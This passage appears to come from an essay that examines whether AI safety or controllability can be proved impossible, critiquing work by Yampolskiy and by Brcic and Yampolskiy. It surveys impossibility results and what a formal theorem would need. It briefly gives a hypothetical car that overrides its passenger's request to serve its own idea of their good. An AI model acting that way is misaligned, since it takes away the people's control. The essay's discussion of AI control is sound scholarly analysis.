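*On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy's 2020 paper, concentrates on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He reasons that anyone who can control that can also control simpler systems. This is a good reason to study the hardest case, but a proof that such a superintelligence can't be controlled would leave open whether simpler systems can be. He accepts that people can verify a noughts-and-crosses program by reading its source code. So the level *c* in statement C, if there is one, lies somewhere between that program and a superintelligence, and a theorem would have to specify where. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, accurately describes its contents as "arguments as well as supporting evidence from multiple domains". Such a case can be persuasive without being a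 theorem.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected dozens of limits that might apply to AI and marked which ones had proofs. Several of them bear directly on safety:

| Claim | Status in the survey | How it relates to C |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiability: people cannot fully verify software, proofs or intelligent agents | Proved | Follows from Rice's theorem, so it is a form of A |
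| Uncontainability: nobody can recognise in advance that a superintelligence will do harm | Proved | Also follows from Rice's theorem |
| Unpredictability: nobody can always predict exactly what a smarter system will do | Proved, with a query about what "superhuman" means | A proof of safety does not need exact predictions |
| Uncontrollability: people cannot stay safely in control of a superior intelligence | Proved only under "degenerate conditions" | Concerns orders that refer to themselves |
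| Unexplainability: no explanation of some decisions is both fully accurate and understandable | Not proved | Concerns explanations, which the argument treats as proofs |

Unverifiability sounds most like C, but it is a form of A and does not imply C. The survey also mentions an extension of Rice's theorem to robots, which rules out a general method for checking whether a robot is behaving ethically and legally while it runs. This is also a form of A, and it does not rule out a robot built around a proof.

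In the entry on uncontrollability, Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the proof covers only explicit control, in which the AI takes every order literally, and that it relies on paradoxical orders such as "disobey this order", which nobody can carry out. They add that the same proof applies to people, and even to a person's control over themselves. Most employers can manage their employees even though every employee is uncontrollable in this sense.

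Yampolskiy also quotes a "theorem" that nobody can keep every advanced AI in the world under control. In the argument, people prove an AI safe, and somebody then alters the program to remove its safeguards. This is a real danger, and no proof about the original program can prevent it. But the argument assumes that people have proved a powerful AI safe, which is impossible if C is true.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that "proofs of 100% guarantees of safety cannot ever be obtained". They give two reasons: deductive systems have limits, and people do not know the axioms of the physical world. The limits they list do not include a form of C for safety, so the first reason does not support such a broad conclusion. The second reason counts against proofs of physical friendliness, but not against proofs of internal friendliness.

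They think people can still obtain probabilistic guarantees, and ask how high the probability must be. Yampolskiy was stricter in 2020, writing that where human survival is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". By that standard, even a proof that C is false would not satisfy him, since any proof about a real machine leaves some chance that the hardware fails.

### The definitions a theorem would need

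To prove C for friendliness, someone would first have to define capability. As with complexity, people must be able to apply the definition before they know whether a proof exists. It should depend on what a program does, not how it is written, or a designer could escape the theorem by rewriting the program. At least some AI that people could build must also meet the definition. Legg's theorem and the Goodstein example both fail this last requirement, because the capabilities they describe take far longer than the age of the universe to exercise.

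Friendliness is harder to define. Yampolskiy illustrates the choices with a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next services. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good. A proof about one of these cars would not cover the others, and people disagree about which car is friendly.

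Some results in the survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy show how a definition of friendliness could go wrong. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting method can combine people's rankings of several options and meet a short list of reasonable conditions. If a definition required an AI to do this, no program would be friendly, and C would be true for a reason unrelated to proof. Another result shows that nobody can work out what people want from their behaviour alone. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win but playing badly, or losing on purpose to please a child. A definition that refers to what people want therefore needs further assumptions about how they make decisions.

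The definition must also describe something that a guard cannot enforce without destroying the capability. Friendliness probably passes this test easily.

The theorem would also have to name the formal system F. A result about PA would matter little if there were a proof in ZFC, so the sceptics would need a result about at least ZFC, and preferably about every extension of it that mathematicians have good reason to accept. They would also have to specify whether the proof is about the AI alone or about the AI together with its guards and the people who can switch it off, because the larger system may be provably safe even if the AI alone is not.

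Finally, the theorem needs a link between capability and unprovability, such as the complexity of Legg's predictors or the growth rate of G. In each case, if F could prove that a capable program had the property, F would be inconsistent. Nobody has found such a link for friendliness, and it is hard to look for one until somebody writes down a definition.
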